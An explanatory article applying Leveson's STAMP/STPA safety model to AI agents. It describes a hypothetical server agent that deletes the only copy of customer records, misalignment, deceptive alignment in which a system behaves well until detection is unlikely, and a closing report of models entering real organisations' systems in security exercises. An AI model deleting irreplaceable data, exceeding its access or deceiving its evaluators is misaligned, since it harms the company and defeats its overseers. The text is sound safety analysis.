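# AI agents as controllers in system-theoretic accident models

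## What is a controller in a system-theoretic accident model?

An accident model explains why accidents happen. Engineers use one, knowingly or not, whenever they investigate a loss or try to prevent another. Most older models describe an accident as a chain of events in which each failure causes the next. For example, moisture gets into a pressurised tank, the metal corrodes, the weakened tank bursts and the fragments injure someone. Prevention then means breaking the chain, perhaps with a protective coating or thicker metal. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson argued that these models suit fairly simple machinery but work poorly for systems full of software. She proposed a replacement called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). In STAMP, a loss occurs because nothing adequately enforced the constraints that keep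 a system's behaviour safe. A controller is a person, program or organisation that enforces such constraints by issuing commands.

### Safety belongs to the whole system

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011), Leveson's book-length treatment of the model, begins by distinguishing safety from reliability. Reliability is the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. An engineer can measure the reliability of a single valve on a test bench, but not its safety, which depends on what the valve connects to, what flows through it and what else is open at the time. In systems theory, which developed in the 1930s and 1940s around work on control engineering and biology, such properties are called emergent because they arise from the way parts interact and have no meaning for one part alone.

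Reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. A chemical plant can reliably make its product while leaking toxins into the neighbourhood. Operators who depart from a written procedure are unreliable by definition, yet some have averted accidents by doing so. Leveson partly blames the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, on operators following the instructions from their training.

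Her most instructive small case is an accident at a batch chemical reactor in England. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water into a condenser. The programmers had instructions to make the computer hold every setting and sound an alarm if any fault occurred in the plant. One day, a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the water flow low, as specified. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

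No part of the plant had failed in Leveson's sense, because she counts a component as failed only when it departs from its requirements. Better valves or a second computer running the same program would not have prevented the accident. Nothing in the plant enforced the rule that the water valve must be open whenever the catalyst valve is open. Leveson calls such a rule a safety constraint. In STAMP, safety consists of enforcing these constraints, which makes it a control problem. Parts still break in STAMP, but the analyst also asks why the controls meant to prevent the breakage or limit its effects did not work.

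Some controls need no controller. A mechanical interlock that physically keeps a catalyst valve from opening while the water valve is shut enforces a safety constraint by its presence alone. Computers replaced many such devices because they were more flexible, but a controller then had to detect the dangerous state, interpret it and respond in time.

### The control loop

A controller and the process it controls form a loop. The controller sends commands, which Leveson calls control actions, through an actuator such as a motor, and receives information about the process, or feedback, through sensors. Disturbances from outside the loop also affect the process. The controller contains a process model (whatever it takes to be true of the process) and a control algorithm (the procedure that picks the next control action from the model, the feedback and any instructions from a higher level). The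 *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the process model as the controller's "beliefs", a term that is close to literal for a person but shorthand for some stored values in a simple program.

Leveson takes four conditions for control from control theory. The controller must have a goal, be able to affect the state of the process (the action condition), be or contain a model of the process (the model condition), and be able to find out the state of the process (the observability condition). In STAMP, the controller's goal is to enforce safety constraints.

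Even a simple thermostat satisfies all four conditions. Its goal is the set temperature, and it acts by switching a heating element on and off. Its model holds the current temperature, the setpoint and perhaps a rule or two about how the temperature changes. A sensor supplies feedback, and each reading updates the model. A model for controlling air traffic needs the same kinds of information, but far more of it: the current state, the required relationships between the variables, and the ways the state can change.

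A thermostat can fail to keep a room warm even when every part works. If a lamp stands beside the sensor, the thermostat's model shows a warm room while the room is actually getting cold. The heating stays off, which would be the right command if the room were warm. Delays cause similar problems because the heater takes time to respond, the room takes longer, and a sensor that samples at intervals gives out-of-date readings.

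A similar failure, at much greater expense, occurred with the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999 during its descent to Mars. The lander's software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, each of the three landing legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect contact with the ground, and the software accepted a signal as touchdown if it lasted for two consecutive readings. Unfolding the legs in mid-air could produce such a signal. Engineers knew about this noise and regarded it as normal. The Mars Program Independent Assessment Team (2000), a panel that reviewed NASA's Mars missions, found no requirement for the software to clear spurious signals before using the sensor data to detect a landing. According to Leveson and Thomas, the engines shut off while the lander was still 40 metres up.

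The software had a goal and could act on the engines, so it met two of the conditions. Observability was weak because the sensors could produce similar signals when a leg unfolded and when it touched down. As a result, the process model recorded a landing while the craft was still in the air, and shutting off the engines is the correct command after a landing.

The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, set up the board that wrote *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000). The lander sent no telemetry during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, though it had little doubt about this one. Leveson holds that the software performed correctly, as its requirements specified, while the board wrote that it "did not behave in the manner intended". Both can be true, because Leveson measures the software against its written requirements and the board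 measures it against what people wanted. If the requirements were themselves wrong, "nothing failed" is a weaker claim than it sounds.

The board's report also shows that an older method had identified the scenario before the landing. A team of more than 50 senior experts had drawn up a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a loss to the failures that could produce it, and had included a premature trigger of the touchdown sensor. The team did not pursue it because the contractor's description of the software's design and testing left them with no concerns. This seems to conflict with a larger claim by Leveson and Thomas. They list the lander among accidents whose causes the older methods cannot identify, because those methods break a system into parts and look for failures. STAMP's advantage here is that it explains why identifying the scenario did not help: the reviewers were controllers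 too, and their model of the software rested on a reassuring description of it.

### From one loop to a control structure

Most systems have many control loops, stacked in levels. Leveson calls this a hierarchical control structure, in which each level imposes constraints on the level beneath it. Control actions go down the hierarchy and feedback comes back up. Anything in the middle is both a controller and a controlled process. An airliner's automation, for example, controls the aircraft's physical systems and is controlled by the flight crew, who take instructions from air traffic control.

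The same diagram also applies to management. Leveson's example is an operations manager who gives work instructions to operators. The instructions may be unsafe, or the operators may ignore sound ones. Without a feedback channel, the manager will not learn of either problem. Every level needs its own process model, and the models get broader and less detailed towards the top. A refinery manager has to know the state of the safety equipment and of the workforce's training, while the head of the oil company needs a less detailed view of all its plants.

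An arrow in a control structure shows only that a channel exists. Leveson and Thomas stress that it does not imply that commands will be obeyed, or that feedback will be accurate or arrive at all. The downward arrows represent control because the sender has both a purpose and authority over the receiver. A pilot who declares an emergency will get a response from air traffic control but has no authority to give it orders, so the declaration counts as feedback.

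### The server-maintenance agent

Suppose a company has an AI agent maintain its servers. An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over many steps by choosing and taking actions, usually through software tools. This one can restart services, change settings and delete stored data. An engineer gives it written instructions and reports to an operations manager.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback it receives |
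|---|---|---|---|
| Operations manager | The engineer | Sets policy and priorities; approves or withdraws use of the agent | The engineer's status and incident reports |
| Engineer | The agent | Writes instructions; grants and revokes permissions; stops the agent | The agent's reports; logs of its activity |
| AI agent | The servers and the data on them | Restarts services; changes settings; deletes stored data | Command output, error messages, disk usage, backup status |

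The agent has the same position in the control structure as the autopilot in the airliner, with a process below it and a person above it. Its goal, in Leveson's sense, includes any safety constraints the company has given it to enforce. Its process model includes which services are running, which storage volumes are in use and where the copies of each record are. It observes all this only through the output of other programs.

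### STPA in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is Leveson's STAMP-based method for finding hazards. It is meant for use before an accident, ideally while the design can still change.

The first step is to define the purpose of the analysis. The analyst asks the system's stakeholders which losses they cannot accept. These need not involve injury. For a pump that lets hospital patients dose their own painkiller, *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) lists unrelieved pain and leaked patient information alongside death and injury. For the server company, one loss is the destruction of customer records. The analyst then identifies hazards, which are system states that will lead to a loss under some worst-case set of outside conditions and that the designers can do something about. One hazard here is that the only copy of a record is open to deletion. The record still exists in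 that state and may survive. The corresponding safety constraint is that the only copy of a record must never be open to deletion.

Beginners tend to write down causes at this stage, such as a distracted operator or a misread instruction. Leveson and Thomas warn against this because an analyst who starts with the causes that come to mind will overlook the others.

Drawing the control structure is the second step, and the table above is a first version of it. Analysts usually begin with a few broad boxes and add detail later. Some gaps show up straight away. For example, a controller may be able to delete data but get no feedback on whether another copy exists.

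In the third step the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. The handbook's worked example is the automatic brake controller of an aircraft. The controller might not brake during the landing roll. It might brake during a normal take-off, or brake too late after touchdown, or stop braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. These illustrate the four types of unsafe control action:

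1. The controller does not provide an action that safety requires.
2. The controller provides an action that leads to a hazard.
3. The controller provides a potentially safe action too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops an action too soon or applies it for too long, which is possible only for actions that have a duration.

Leveson and Thomas call this set provably complete. They count braking too hard or too gently as a way of providing the action wrongly, so it doesn't need a separate category.

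Whether a control action is unsafe depends on its context, since no engineer would build in a command that was unsafe in all circumstances. Deleting a volume (a named block of storage) is routine when another copy of its contents exists. The unsafe control action for the server company must therefore include the context, as in "the agent deletes a volume that holds the only copy of customer records." The command marks the only copy for erasure, which is the hazard, and the loss follows unless someone intervenes quickly. The context must be the actual state of the system, not what the agent believes it to be. The analyst also cannot dismiss this unsafe control action because the company runs nightly backups, since STPA is a worst-case method and the backup may not have run.

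The fourth step is to write loss scenarios, which explain how a loss could occur. In some, a safe command never takes effect, as when the engineer orders the agent to stop but the order arrives after the deletion. Others explain why a controller would issue the unsafe command. For example, the backup program may have reported a job as complete when it had copied nothing, so the agent's process model listed a second copy that did not exist. Operators at Three Mile Island were misled in the same way. They commanded a valve to move and received an indication that it had, but the wiring showed only that power had reached the valve. Alternatively, the engineer may have told the agent to remove unused volumes without defining "unused".

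A careless technician or an ordinary clean-up script could take the agent's place in either of those scenarios. A third possibility is that the agent had accurate information and clear instructions but deleted the volume anyway because doing so got the task finished. The agent is a learned controller, meaning that its behaviour comes from training and not from rules that engineers wrote. Misalignment is a difference between the goals an AI system actually pursues and those its designers or users intended. Leveson's goal condition refers to the constraints a controller is supposed to enforce, but training may have left the agent pursuing something else.

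Leveson writes that any controller, "human or automated", needs a model of its process, and the automated controllers in her examples run programs that engineers specified. To explain a bad decision by such a program, Leveson and Thomas direct the analyst to the specification of its control algorithm and the code that implements it, while for a person they point to training, procedures and past experience. The server agent is a program, but nobody wrote a specification of how it decides, and its training had little in common with a technician's. These differences raise the question of whether an accident model written for people and conventional software can account for the agent's behavior.

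## Is an AI component a controller, a sensor or part of what is controlled?

In the control structure for the server company, the AI agent is between the engineer and the servers, but another analyst could correctly place it elsewhere. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst", and the boxes in their diagrams stand for functions, not pieces of equipment. A large language model (a neural network trained on huge amounts of text) makes the agent's decisions, and an analyst can represent it as a controller, a sensor or part of a controlled process. This choice matters because, in the third step of STPA, analysts look for unsafe control actions only along the arrows they have marked as control.

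### Three drawings of one agent

Suppose three analysts study the same agent and servers to work out how the company could lose its customer records. Each puts the agent in a different place in the control structure.

| Place of the agent | An unsafe control action that appears | What the drawing reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller of the servers | The agent deletes a volume that holds the only copy of the records | What the agent has to know before each command, and which readings it lacks | How the engineer's instructions and the choice of model led to the command |
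| The engineer's source of information | The engineer deletes that volume after the agent lists it as unused | How far the engineer's picture of the servers depends on the agent, and whether any other reading could contradict it | Anything the agent does without asking |
| Part of the process the engineer controls | The engineer installs a new version of the model before testing it | Whether the engineer can steer, limit and stop the agent in time | Which server command does the damage, and what the agent takes to be true when it issues the command |

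Because this agent can delete data, most analysts would start by drawing it as a controller. A more cautious company might let it only inspect the servers and report, which would make it look like a sensor, but a component that only reports may still be making decisions. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines tools in which a language model helps engineers write hazard analyses. The model only gives the engineers information, but the paper applies STPA to the tool itself and draws the model as a controller, alongside the software that validates its output, the gate that releases reports and the engineer on call. Drawing the tool this way exposes an unlogged model call, a report emailed with validation errors remaining, and a doctored system description that steers the analysis. An analyst who drew the whole tool as a sensor might have recorded only "wrong feedback". *Hazard Analysis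 for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) also treats the monitoring and analysis components of self-adapting software as controllers.

Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025), in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, analyze a chat assistant that recommends hiking trails. They treat its language model as part of what is controlled, an unreliable component that other controllers must manage. The control action they examine is data scientists changing the model's version or its prompts (the written instructions it works from). This action is unsafe if, for example, the data scientists upgrade the model without thorough analysis, which might happen because they trust a new release and never check how it works with the service that supplies the trail data. Hong and colleagues also found a flaw in the first design of the controls, which included a monitoring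 dashboard but no procedure to make sure that anyone looked at it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, also put the AI inside the controlled process, under a human controller.

### Controller and controlled at once

An agent that operates tools under human supervision is both a controller and part of what is controlled. Barrett and colleagues call this a "dual-role", and *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) diagrams a software-writing agent this way. An airliner's automation also has both roles, so STAMP needs no new category for AI agents. The analyst should show both control loops on one diagram, because some hazards come from how the loops connect.

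At the server company, the engineer sends commands to the servers through the agent and gets much of her information about them through it too. One error can therefore both cause harm and conceal it. If the agent wrongly records that a second copy exists, it may delete the volume and then report that the records are safe. Leveson and Thomas allow arrows that skip a level, as when pilots who normally brake through the automation apply the brakes manually in an emergency. The engineer likewise needs to get backup status directly from the backup program and to be able to revoke the agent's access without going through the agent.

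The engineer also needs two process models, one of the agent and one of the servers. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), a guide to hazard analysis for AI systems, notes that a human controller's mental model includes beliefs about the automatic controller as well as the process below it. A new version of the language model could make her beliefs about the agent wrong even if the servers hadn't changed.

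### Opening the model: DeepSTPA

All of these drawings treat the model as a closed box. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) looks inside it. The paper first surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine-learning components, most often self-driving vehicles. Only two of them modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and none analysed the parts within a component. The root cause of a machine-learning failure may lie in the training data, the training process or the design of the network, and an analyst who examines only the finished system may never find it.

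DeepSTPA keeps the steps of STPA but adds two sets of control loops to the diagram. One set follows the life cycle, from preparing data through training and evaluation to deployment. The other covers the network's layers, the successive stages of computation that turn an input into an output.

Qi and colleagues tried the method on an automatic emergency braking system, which brakes when a driver reacts too late or not at all. Its controller is a neural network that learns by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which a reward function scores each result. The network estimates the total future reward for each available action and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Ordinary STPA finds that this component might not send the correct braking signal. DeepSTPA adds four more specific entries:

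- A developer designs an incomplete reward function, for instance by leaving out a secondary goal.
- A developer chooses a wrong hyperparameter, which is a setting of the training process.
- A layer that picks out features of the input scans it through too large a window, or in steps that are too long, and extracts too little information.
- The network's highest estimated reward differs from the highest reward actually available.

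The paper suggests causes for the last of these, such as rewards that come too rarely during training, which it addresses by requiring intermediate rewards.

There is little evidence that DeepSTPA works better than STPA. Qi and colleagues, who developed DeepSTPA, compared it with an earlier STPA study of emergency braking. They rated DeepSTPA "comprehensive" at finding hazards and causes and STPA "partial", but did not support these ratings with a count of hazards. They also rated DeepSTPA's cost and difficulty high and STPA's low. They call the result unsurprising, since a diagram with more control actions will produce more unsafe ones.

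The life-cycle loops seem the more useful addition. A developer who designs a reward function is a controller by any of Leveson's tests, with a goal, a means of acting and feedback from evaluation. A layer has no goal of its own and no authority over the next layer. The developer chooses the size of its window, so the analyst could list that entry as a developer's unsafe control action without losing any information. The loss scenario would then include the layer's behaviour as part of the explanation. *RL-STPA* (2026) has since reinterpreted the steps of STPA for controllers trained by reinforcement learning.

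### Leaving the model closed: a neural pilot with a safety filter

By contrast, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) analyses what surrounds the neural network without examining its internals. It considers a hypothetical flight test called Have Leash, in which the network flies one aircraft, the wingman, into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. In an arrangement known as run-time assurance, a safety filter checks whether each command from the network risks a collision with the lead or a departure from the permitted airspace. A separate monitor hands control to a human safety pilot if a quantity such as airspeed or roll exceeds its limit, and the pilot can also take over at any time.

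The filter changes the network's command as little as possible. Call that command u₀ and the command actually sent to the aircraft u. At each moment the filter solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u₀‖² subject to ḣ + α(h) ≥ 0 for every safety constraint

Here h is a safety margin, ḣ is its rate of change under the command u, and α is a function that rises with h and is zero when h is zero. The margin has to allow for momentum, because a wingman at the minimum distance may be closing too fast to avoid a collision. Suppose α(h) is half of h per second. When the margin is 200 metres, the filter lets it shrink by up to 100 metres per second. At 20 metres the limit is 10 metres per second, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all. If the network's command meets every constraint, the filter passes it on unchanged.

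In the control structure diagram, the network is a controller. Its commands pass through the filter to a selector, which chooses between the filtered command and the pilot's. Hobbs and colleagues carried out the analysis before anyone had built the system, so it produced requirements and design questions, not observed failures. It showed that the diagram needed six more signals. Four carry information, including the network's status and plan, which go to the crew. The other two carry settings from the crew to the network and the filter.

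Several requirements concern the filter itself. The crew may have to change the airspace boundary during a flight, so the interface must check that the aircraft is far enough inside the new boundary for the filter to keep it there. If the filter fails, it must alert the pilot and send an error signal that automatically gives him control. The designers must also decide how often the filter may miss an unsafe command or correct a safe one.

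Hobbs and colleagues also listed "soft" safety constraints, such as keeping out of the lead aircraft's jet wash, which a wingman can cross briefly but should not linger in. The filter does not enforce these constraints, and one requirement is that the pilot knows it doesn't.

The filter does not depend on how the network reaches its decisions, so it can also supervise other controllers. The test plan includes flights with a scripted controller in the network's place. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) puts either a human or a neural network in the supervised role. It calls run-time assurance the most likely near-term path to certifying advanced control systems, until engineers can prove properties of neural networks.

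Much of this has since been tested in flight. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) used drones in place of spacecraft. According to Edwards Air Force Base, machine-learning agents have flown the X-62A, one of the two aircraft considered for Have Leash, and the safety pilots never had to switch them off during mock dogfights. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports flights on that aircraft in which a filter of the same mathematical type supervised a human pilot, who was the controller.

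Researchers have also applied the idea to software agents. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) trains a monitor to predict when a language-model agent is heading for a violation, and a fallback policy to substitute a safe action. It tests them in simulations of driving, online shopping and driver assistance. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) builds a filter from an agent's logs and seeks a single bound on the risk of irreversible harm that holds for every controller the filter admits. Its experiments apply a filter built from a scripted agent's logs to that agent and to three language models.

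In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) combine such a filter with STPA. They adapt the method to derive rules for an agent, and propose that separate software, independent of the agent, enforce the rules whenever the agent calls a tool. Their example is a calendar agent that moves a meeting to make room for a medical appointment and tells colleagues what the appointment is for. One rule blocks private event details from outgoing email. In a formal model of the system, an automated checker soon found leaks when the rules were absent, but found none when they were present, in any sequence of steps up to a set length.

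A filter for the server agent would depend on other programs for facts such as "this volume holds the only copy", a problem the aircraft's filter largely avoids because an aircraft's position is measured. Doshi and colleagues recognise this problem and propose that every tool label its data, for example as private or not. The filter is itself a controller with a process model, and a false label would make that model wrong, just as a false backup report does to the agent's. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) adds that run-time filtering alone usually cannot make a poorly scoped agent with broad tool access safe. The server company therefore has reason to ask whether its agent needs permission to delete data at all.

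### Does training belong inside the boundary?

A network is a controlled process during training, when developers shape it through data and rewards, and becomes a controller after deployment. Whether an analysis should cover both periods depends on who is doing the analysis. Leveson and Thomas advise drawing the system boundary around whatever its designers have some control over. For example, the engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind that might carry a radioactive release towards a city, so they treat the wind as an outside condition, assume the worst case and concentrate on the release.

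If the server company rents its language model from a developer, the model's training is outside the company's system boundary, as the wind is, but inside the developer's. The company cannot change the reward function, so it should assume that training may have gone badly and look for constraints among the things it does control: which version it installs, how it tests that version, what permissions it grants and how it stops the agent.

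The Have Leash analysis leaves out training, although the designers control it, and so can miss flaws introduced there. Hobbs and colleagues analysed only the period between switching the network on and switching it off in flight, but the plan was to teach it the soft constraints during training. The filter does not enforce those constraints, so they depend on the training and on the pilot's vigilance, and no loop in the diagram covers the training. A reward function that failed to penalise lingering in jet wash would be the first entry on DeepSTPA's list.

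### A rule for choosing

Leveson and Thomas treat purposeful decisions, supervision and authority as signs of control. Their guidance suggests asking, for each important action, what decides it, on what information and with what authority. The analyst should consider each action separately because an agent can have different roles in different actions.

The server agent restarts services on its own, so for restarts it is a controller. Suppose the company changes its rules so that the agent may only propose deletions, which the engineer approves. If she checks each volume against the backup program's own records, the agent is a source of information and she is the controller. If she sees only the agent's summary and approves a hundred deletions a day, the agent in effect decides, even though she has the authority. The analyst should then draw the agent as the controller of deletions and her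 approval as a control action over the agent that she may give when she shouldn't. Doshi and colleagues warn that frequent requests for confirmation lead to habituation. In either case the agent is also part of the process she controls, because she can instruct, restrict and stop it.

Labelling mistakes are often harmless. Leveson and Thomas point out that an analyst who marks a control action as feedback will miss it in the third step but should find the same scenarios in the fourth, which covers what happens when feedback is missing or late. This works only for arrows on the diagram, so it would not help an analyst who had left out the training process altogether.

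Even with a shared rule, analysts will draw different structures, which is an objection to the whole method. Carlucci and colleagues concede that people working from the same sources would plausibly produce different diagrams and different lists of hazards. They reply that this is true of qualitative safety methods generally, and that such methods are meant to make judgements auditable rather than eliminate them. This is a good answer when the judgement is visible in the diagram. If the diagram shows the agent as a source of information, a reviewer can ask the engineer how she checks a volume before deleting it, and correct the diagram if she doesn't. Omissions are harder to audit because a reviewer sees nothing to question. As a precaution, two teams can draw the structure separately and compare their diagrams before either lists any unsafe control actions.

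## Where does misalignment fit among the causes of unsafe control?

In the fourth step of STPA, an analyst who has modeled the server agent as the controller of deletions explains why it might delete a volume that holds the only copy of customer records. Leveson classifies the flaws that can arise at each point of a control loop, and the analyst can use this classification as a checklist. It covers controllers that have wrong information, are badly designed, conflict with one another, or give commands that are not carried out. It has no entry for a controller that pursues a goal of its own, so an analyst who suspects misalignment has to decide how to classify it.

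### Leveson's classification

She first separates controllers that fail to enforce a safety constraint from controllers that give sound commands that are not carried out. She then looks for what could go wrong at each point in the control loop.

| Flaw | An example from Leveson | A similar flaw at the server company |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or missing input from above | In 1994 American fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq. The fighter pilots had a list of aircraft that needed a special radio mode, and the list left out Black Hawks | The engineer's list of protected volumes leaves out one that holds customer records |
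| Inadequate control algorithm | Designers of pacemakers assumed that patients would lie still while a doctor programmed the device, but doctors later gave pacemakers to children | The agent follows a clean-up rule from the time when every volume had a nightly copy |
| Flawed process model | Software on the Ariane 5 rocket read an error message as flight data | The agent's records show a second copy that does not exist |
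| Faults in actuators or the controlled process | A process lacks something it needs to carry out a command, such as power | The agent orders a backup, but the backup disk is full |
| Poor coordination between controllers | Two aircraft collided over Germany in 2002 after an on-board warning system and a ground controller gave conflicting advice | The agent and a technician clear the same disks, and each assumes that the other has kept a copy |

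Leveson considers a process model that doesn't match the process the most common of these causes.

Because Leveson equates a controller's goal with enforcing its safety constraints, a controller in her theory can fail to achieve its goal but cannot have a different one. This is reasonable for conventional software, which has no purpose beyond its specification, but less so for people, who may knowingly cut corners under production pressure. Leveson deliberately leaves this gap open for human controllers. In a short passage on human decisions, she writes that treating values as one more input to the controller "oversimplifies their role and origin", and that it is too early to classify such influences.

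### One deletion, two explanations

Suppose the agent has deleted the volume and the log shows only the command. A false report may have led it to believe that a backup existed. Or it may have known that no copy existed and deleted the volume anyway, because the engineer had asked it to bring storage costs under a target. The command and the loss are the same in both cases, but the cases differ in whether the agent would have deleted the volume knowing that no copy existed.

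Some arithmetic makes this test more precise. Let s be the money that the deletion saves, q the probability, in the agent's view, that no other copy exists, and w the weight in dollars that the agent gives to losing the records. An agent that compares the two deletes the volume when

s > q × w

Suppose the deletion saves $200 and the company values the records at $1 million. An agent that shares the company's valuation will delete the volume only if it puts the chance that this is the only copy below 1 in 5,000. After reading a false backup report, it might put the chance at 1 in 10,000. The expected loss is then $100, less than the saving, so this misinformed agent deletes the volume. If it learns that this is the only copy, the expected loss rises to $1 million and it doesn't delete the volume.

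An indifferent agent values the records at only $100. It would delete the volume even if it were certain that the records would be lost, because the saving matters more to it. Better backup reports would stop the misinformed agent from deleting the volume, but not the indifferent one.

A reckless agent, with a weight of $250, is harder to classify. It stops if it is certain that the volume is the only copy, so it passes a test that only supplies the truth. But it deletes the volume at any probability below 80%, while the company would want it to stop at 1 in 5,000. So an analyst also has to vary the strength of the evidence. Real agents may not calculate anything like this, but the formula shows that an analyst cannot tell from one command whether the belief or the weight was wrong.

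### Trying the existing headings

The cost target came from the engineer, so the analyst would naturally look first at the input from above. If she never mentioned customer records, the agent may have done as she asked, and the flaw is in her instructions. The analyst can check by adding the missing instruction. If the agent then leaves the volume alone, the original instructions were at fault. But if the agent deletes the only copy of a record after reading that it must never do so, the instructions no longer explain the deletion.

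Misalignment seems to fit more naturally under the control algorithm. Leveson uses the term both for the procedures that engineers design for machines and for those that people follow, which depend on training and experience. By this definition, nearly everything a learned controller does between receiving information and issuing a command is its control algorithm, so misalignment is a flaw in it. But this category is too broad to be much help. It covers both an agent that deletes a volume too early because it doesn't allow for the hour that a backup takes and an agent that doesn't care whether the backup finishes. A rule about waiting would fix the first agent, but the second would have no reason to follow it unless breaking it interfered with the agent's own goals. In all of Leveson's own examples under this heading, such as neglected time delays and procedures that nobody updated, the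 controller pursues the right goal by poor means.

Misalignment could also be classed as a flaw in the process model. Leveson includes in that model the required relationships between the variables of the process, so one could say that the misaligned agent's model lacks the relationship "every record has at least one copy". Alternatively, the agent may wrongly believe that the company would happily give up old records for cheaper storage. Both are errors of belief, and an agent that wanted to do what the company required would respond to correction. But an agent with no errors in its process model can know exactly what the company requires and still give it little weight, as an employee can recite a rule that he intends to break.

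From the engineer's position, the agent is a controlled process that did not follow a command to delete. Leveson writes that when a controlled process is itself a controller, the flaws in how it carries out commands are those she has already described for controllers. Her list of those flaws has no entry for the controller's goal. Disobedience is also an unreliable sign of misalignment. Barrett and colleagues describe an AI system that refuses a command because it recognises that obeying would breach a safety constraint its designers intended. A well-aligned agent might likewise refuse if the engineer mistakenly ordered it to delete the only copy.

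Poor coordination can be ruled out quickly, since it takes at least two controllers and a single agent can be misaligned on its own.

### The supervisor's false picture of the agent

Barrett and colleagues, whose AI system sits under a human controller, choose another route. They treat three kinds of misalignment as flaws in the human's process model:

- In outer misalignment, the developers want one thing but the reward function rewards something slightly different, and their tests do not reveal the difference.
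- In inner misalignment, training produces a system that pursues some other objective, although its behaviour in tests looks right.
- In deceptive alignment, the system recognises that it is being tested and behaves well until detection is unlikely.

In each case the human believes the system pursues the intended objective and supervises it accordingly. At the server company, outer misalignment could arise if the developer rewarded the agent for freeing disk space, as a proxy for keeping servers tidy, and all the test servers happened to have backups. The engineer would then see that the agent had never lost a record.

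This explains why the engineer allowed the agent to delete data without approval. The test of correcting the belief also applies to her. If she had known what the agent was pursuing, she would presumably have revoked its permission, even if better information about the servers would not have changed what the agent did.

Her false belief is still distinct from the agent's misalignment, and either can occur without the other. She might know that the agent sacrifices records for savings but keep it running because the company has come to depend on it. Barrett and colleagues list this kind of dependence as a flaw in the human's control algorithm. Her process model would then be accurate, but the agent would still be misaligned. She might also have a false picture of a well-aligned agent, for instance by overestimating its abilities, which is another of their scenarios.

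Barrett and colleagues classify one scenario in two ways. In one table, they list an AI system that obeys commands only when they suit its own goals as a failure of the human's process model, but in the text they describe it as a problem in the controlled process. This is defensible, since they say that most scenarios involve several components. Choosing the human's process model also fits their scope. They exclude automated AI controllers and do not attempt to address alignment itself, so the AI system is never the controller in their analysis. The server agent is a controller, so an explanation of the deletion has to cover both its control loop and the engineer's.

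### Preferences as a condition of control

*Safety management* (Wahlström and Rollenhagen, 2014), which is mainly about nuclear power plants and the organisations that run them, gives four necessary conditions for control. Three match Leveson's, but the fourth replaces her goal with a preference relation, which separates desired outcomes from undesired ones.

Leveson's goal always consists of the safety constraints, but a preference relation can have any content. It can also weigh one thing against another, such as time spent outside the safe states against the resources a command uses, which is the comparison between w and s in the arithmetic above. A controller with the wrong preferences can satisfy all four conditions and competently steer the process into a state that nobody else wants.

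Wahlström and Rollenhagen expect each level in an ordinary hierarchy to get its preferences from the level above. They also discuss "polycentric" control, in which parts of a system act autonomously and have their own objectives, and they warn that nothing guarantees these parts will act for the benefit of the whole. Although they do not apply these ideas to AI, the server agent combines the two arrangements. The engineer supplies some of its preferences in her instructions, but it may have acquired others in training without her knowledge.

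The engineer would find the agent's preferences hard to observe. Wahlström and Rollenhagen propose describing the state of a small group of staff who review operating incidents by the group's values, motivation and competence. They think it very doubtful that managers could fully observe that state. Unlike those managers, the engineer can put the same agent through the same decision many times and change a single fact.

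Within STPA, the closest thing to a category for goals is in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, a set of teaching slides (Thomas, 2024). Thomas distinguishes scenarios in which a controller acts unsafely despite correct input about the state of the process from those in which the feedback is inadequate. The indifferent agent belongs in the first group and the misinformed agent in the second. Among the possible causes for the first group, he lists the controller's "responsibilities (e.g., desired end states)" separately from its control algorithm, its process model and its rules for interpreting input. Responsibilities may be fixed in the design, supplied while the system is running, or developed and changed by the controller itself.

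This gives the analyst somewhere to write down an unwanted goal. The word "responsibilities" is a poor fit, though, because it normally means what a controller is supposed to do. If training has left the agent preferring free disk space to customer records, nobody assigned that preference, and the agent did not develop it while working. *Engineering for Humans* (France and Thomas, 2017) presents an earlier extension of STPA, in which the analyst asks why an unsafe act might appear appropriate to a human operator in the situation. For the indifferent agent, the answer is that the act is appropriate by its own standard.

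### Models that discounted the evidence

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has come close to applying the test of correcting the belief to real incidents, and reports the results in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). The models had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information in security exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. In four incidents they entered the systems of real organisations.

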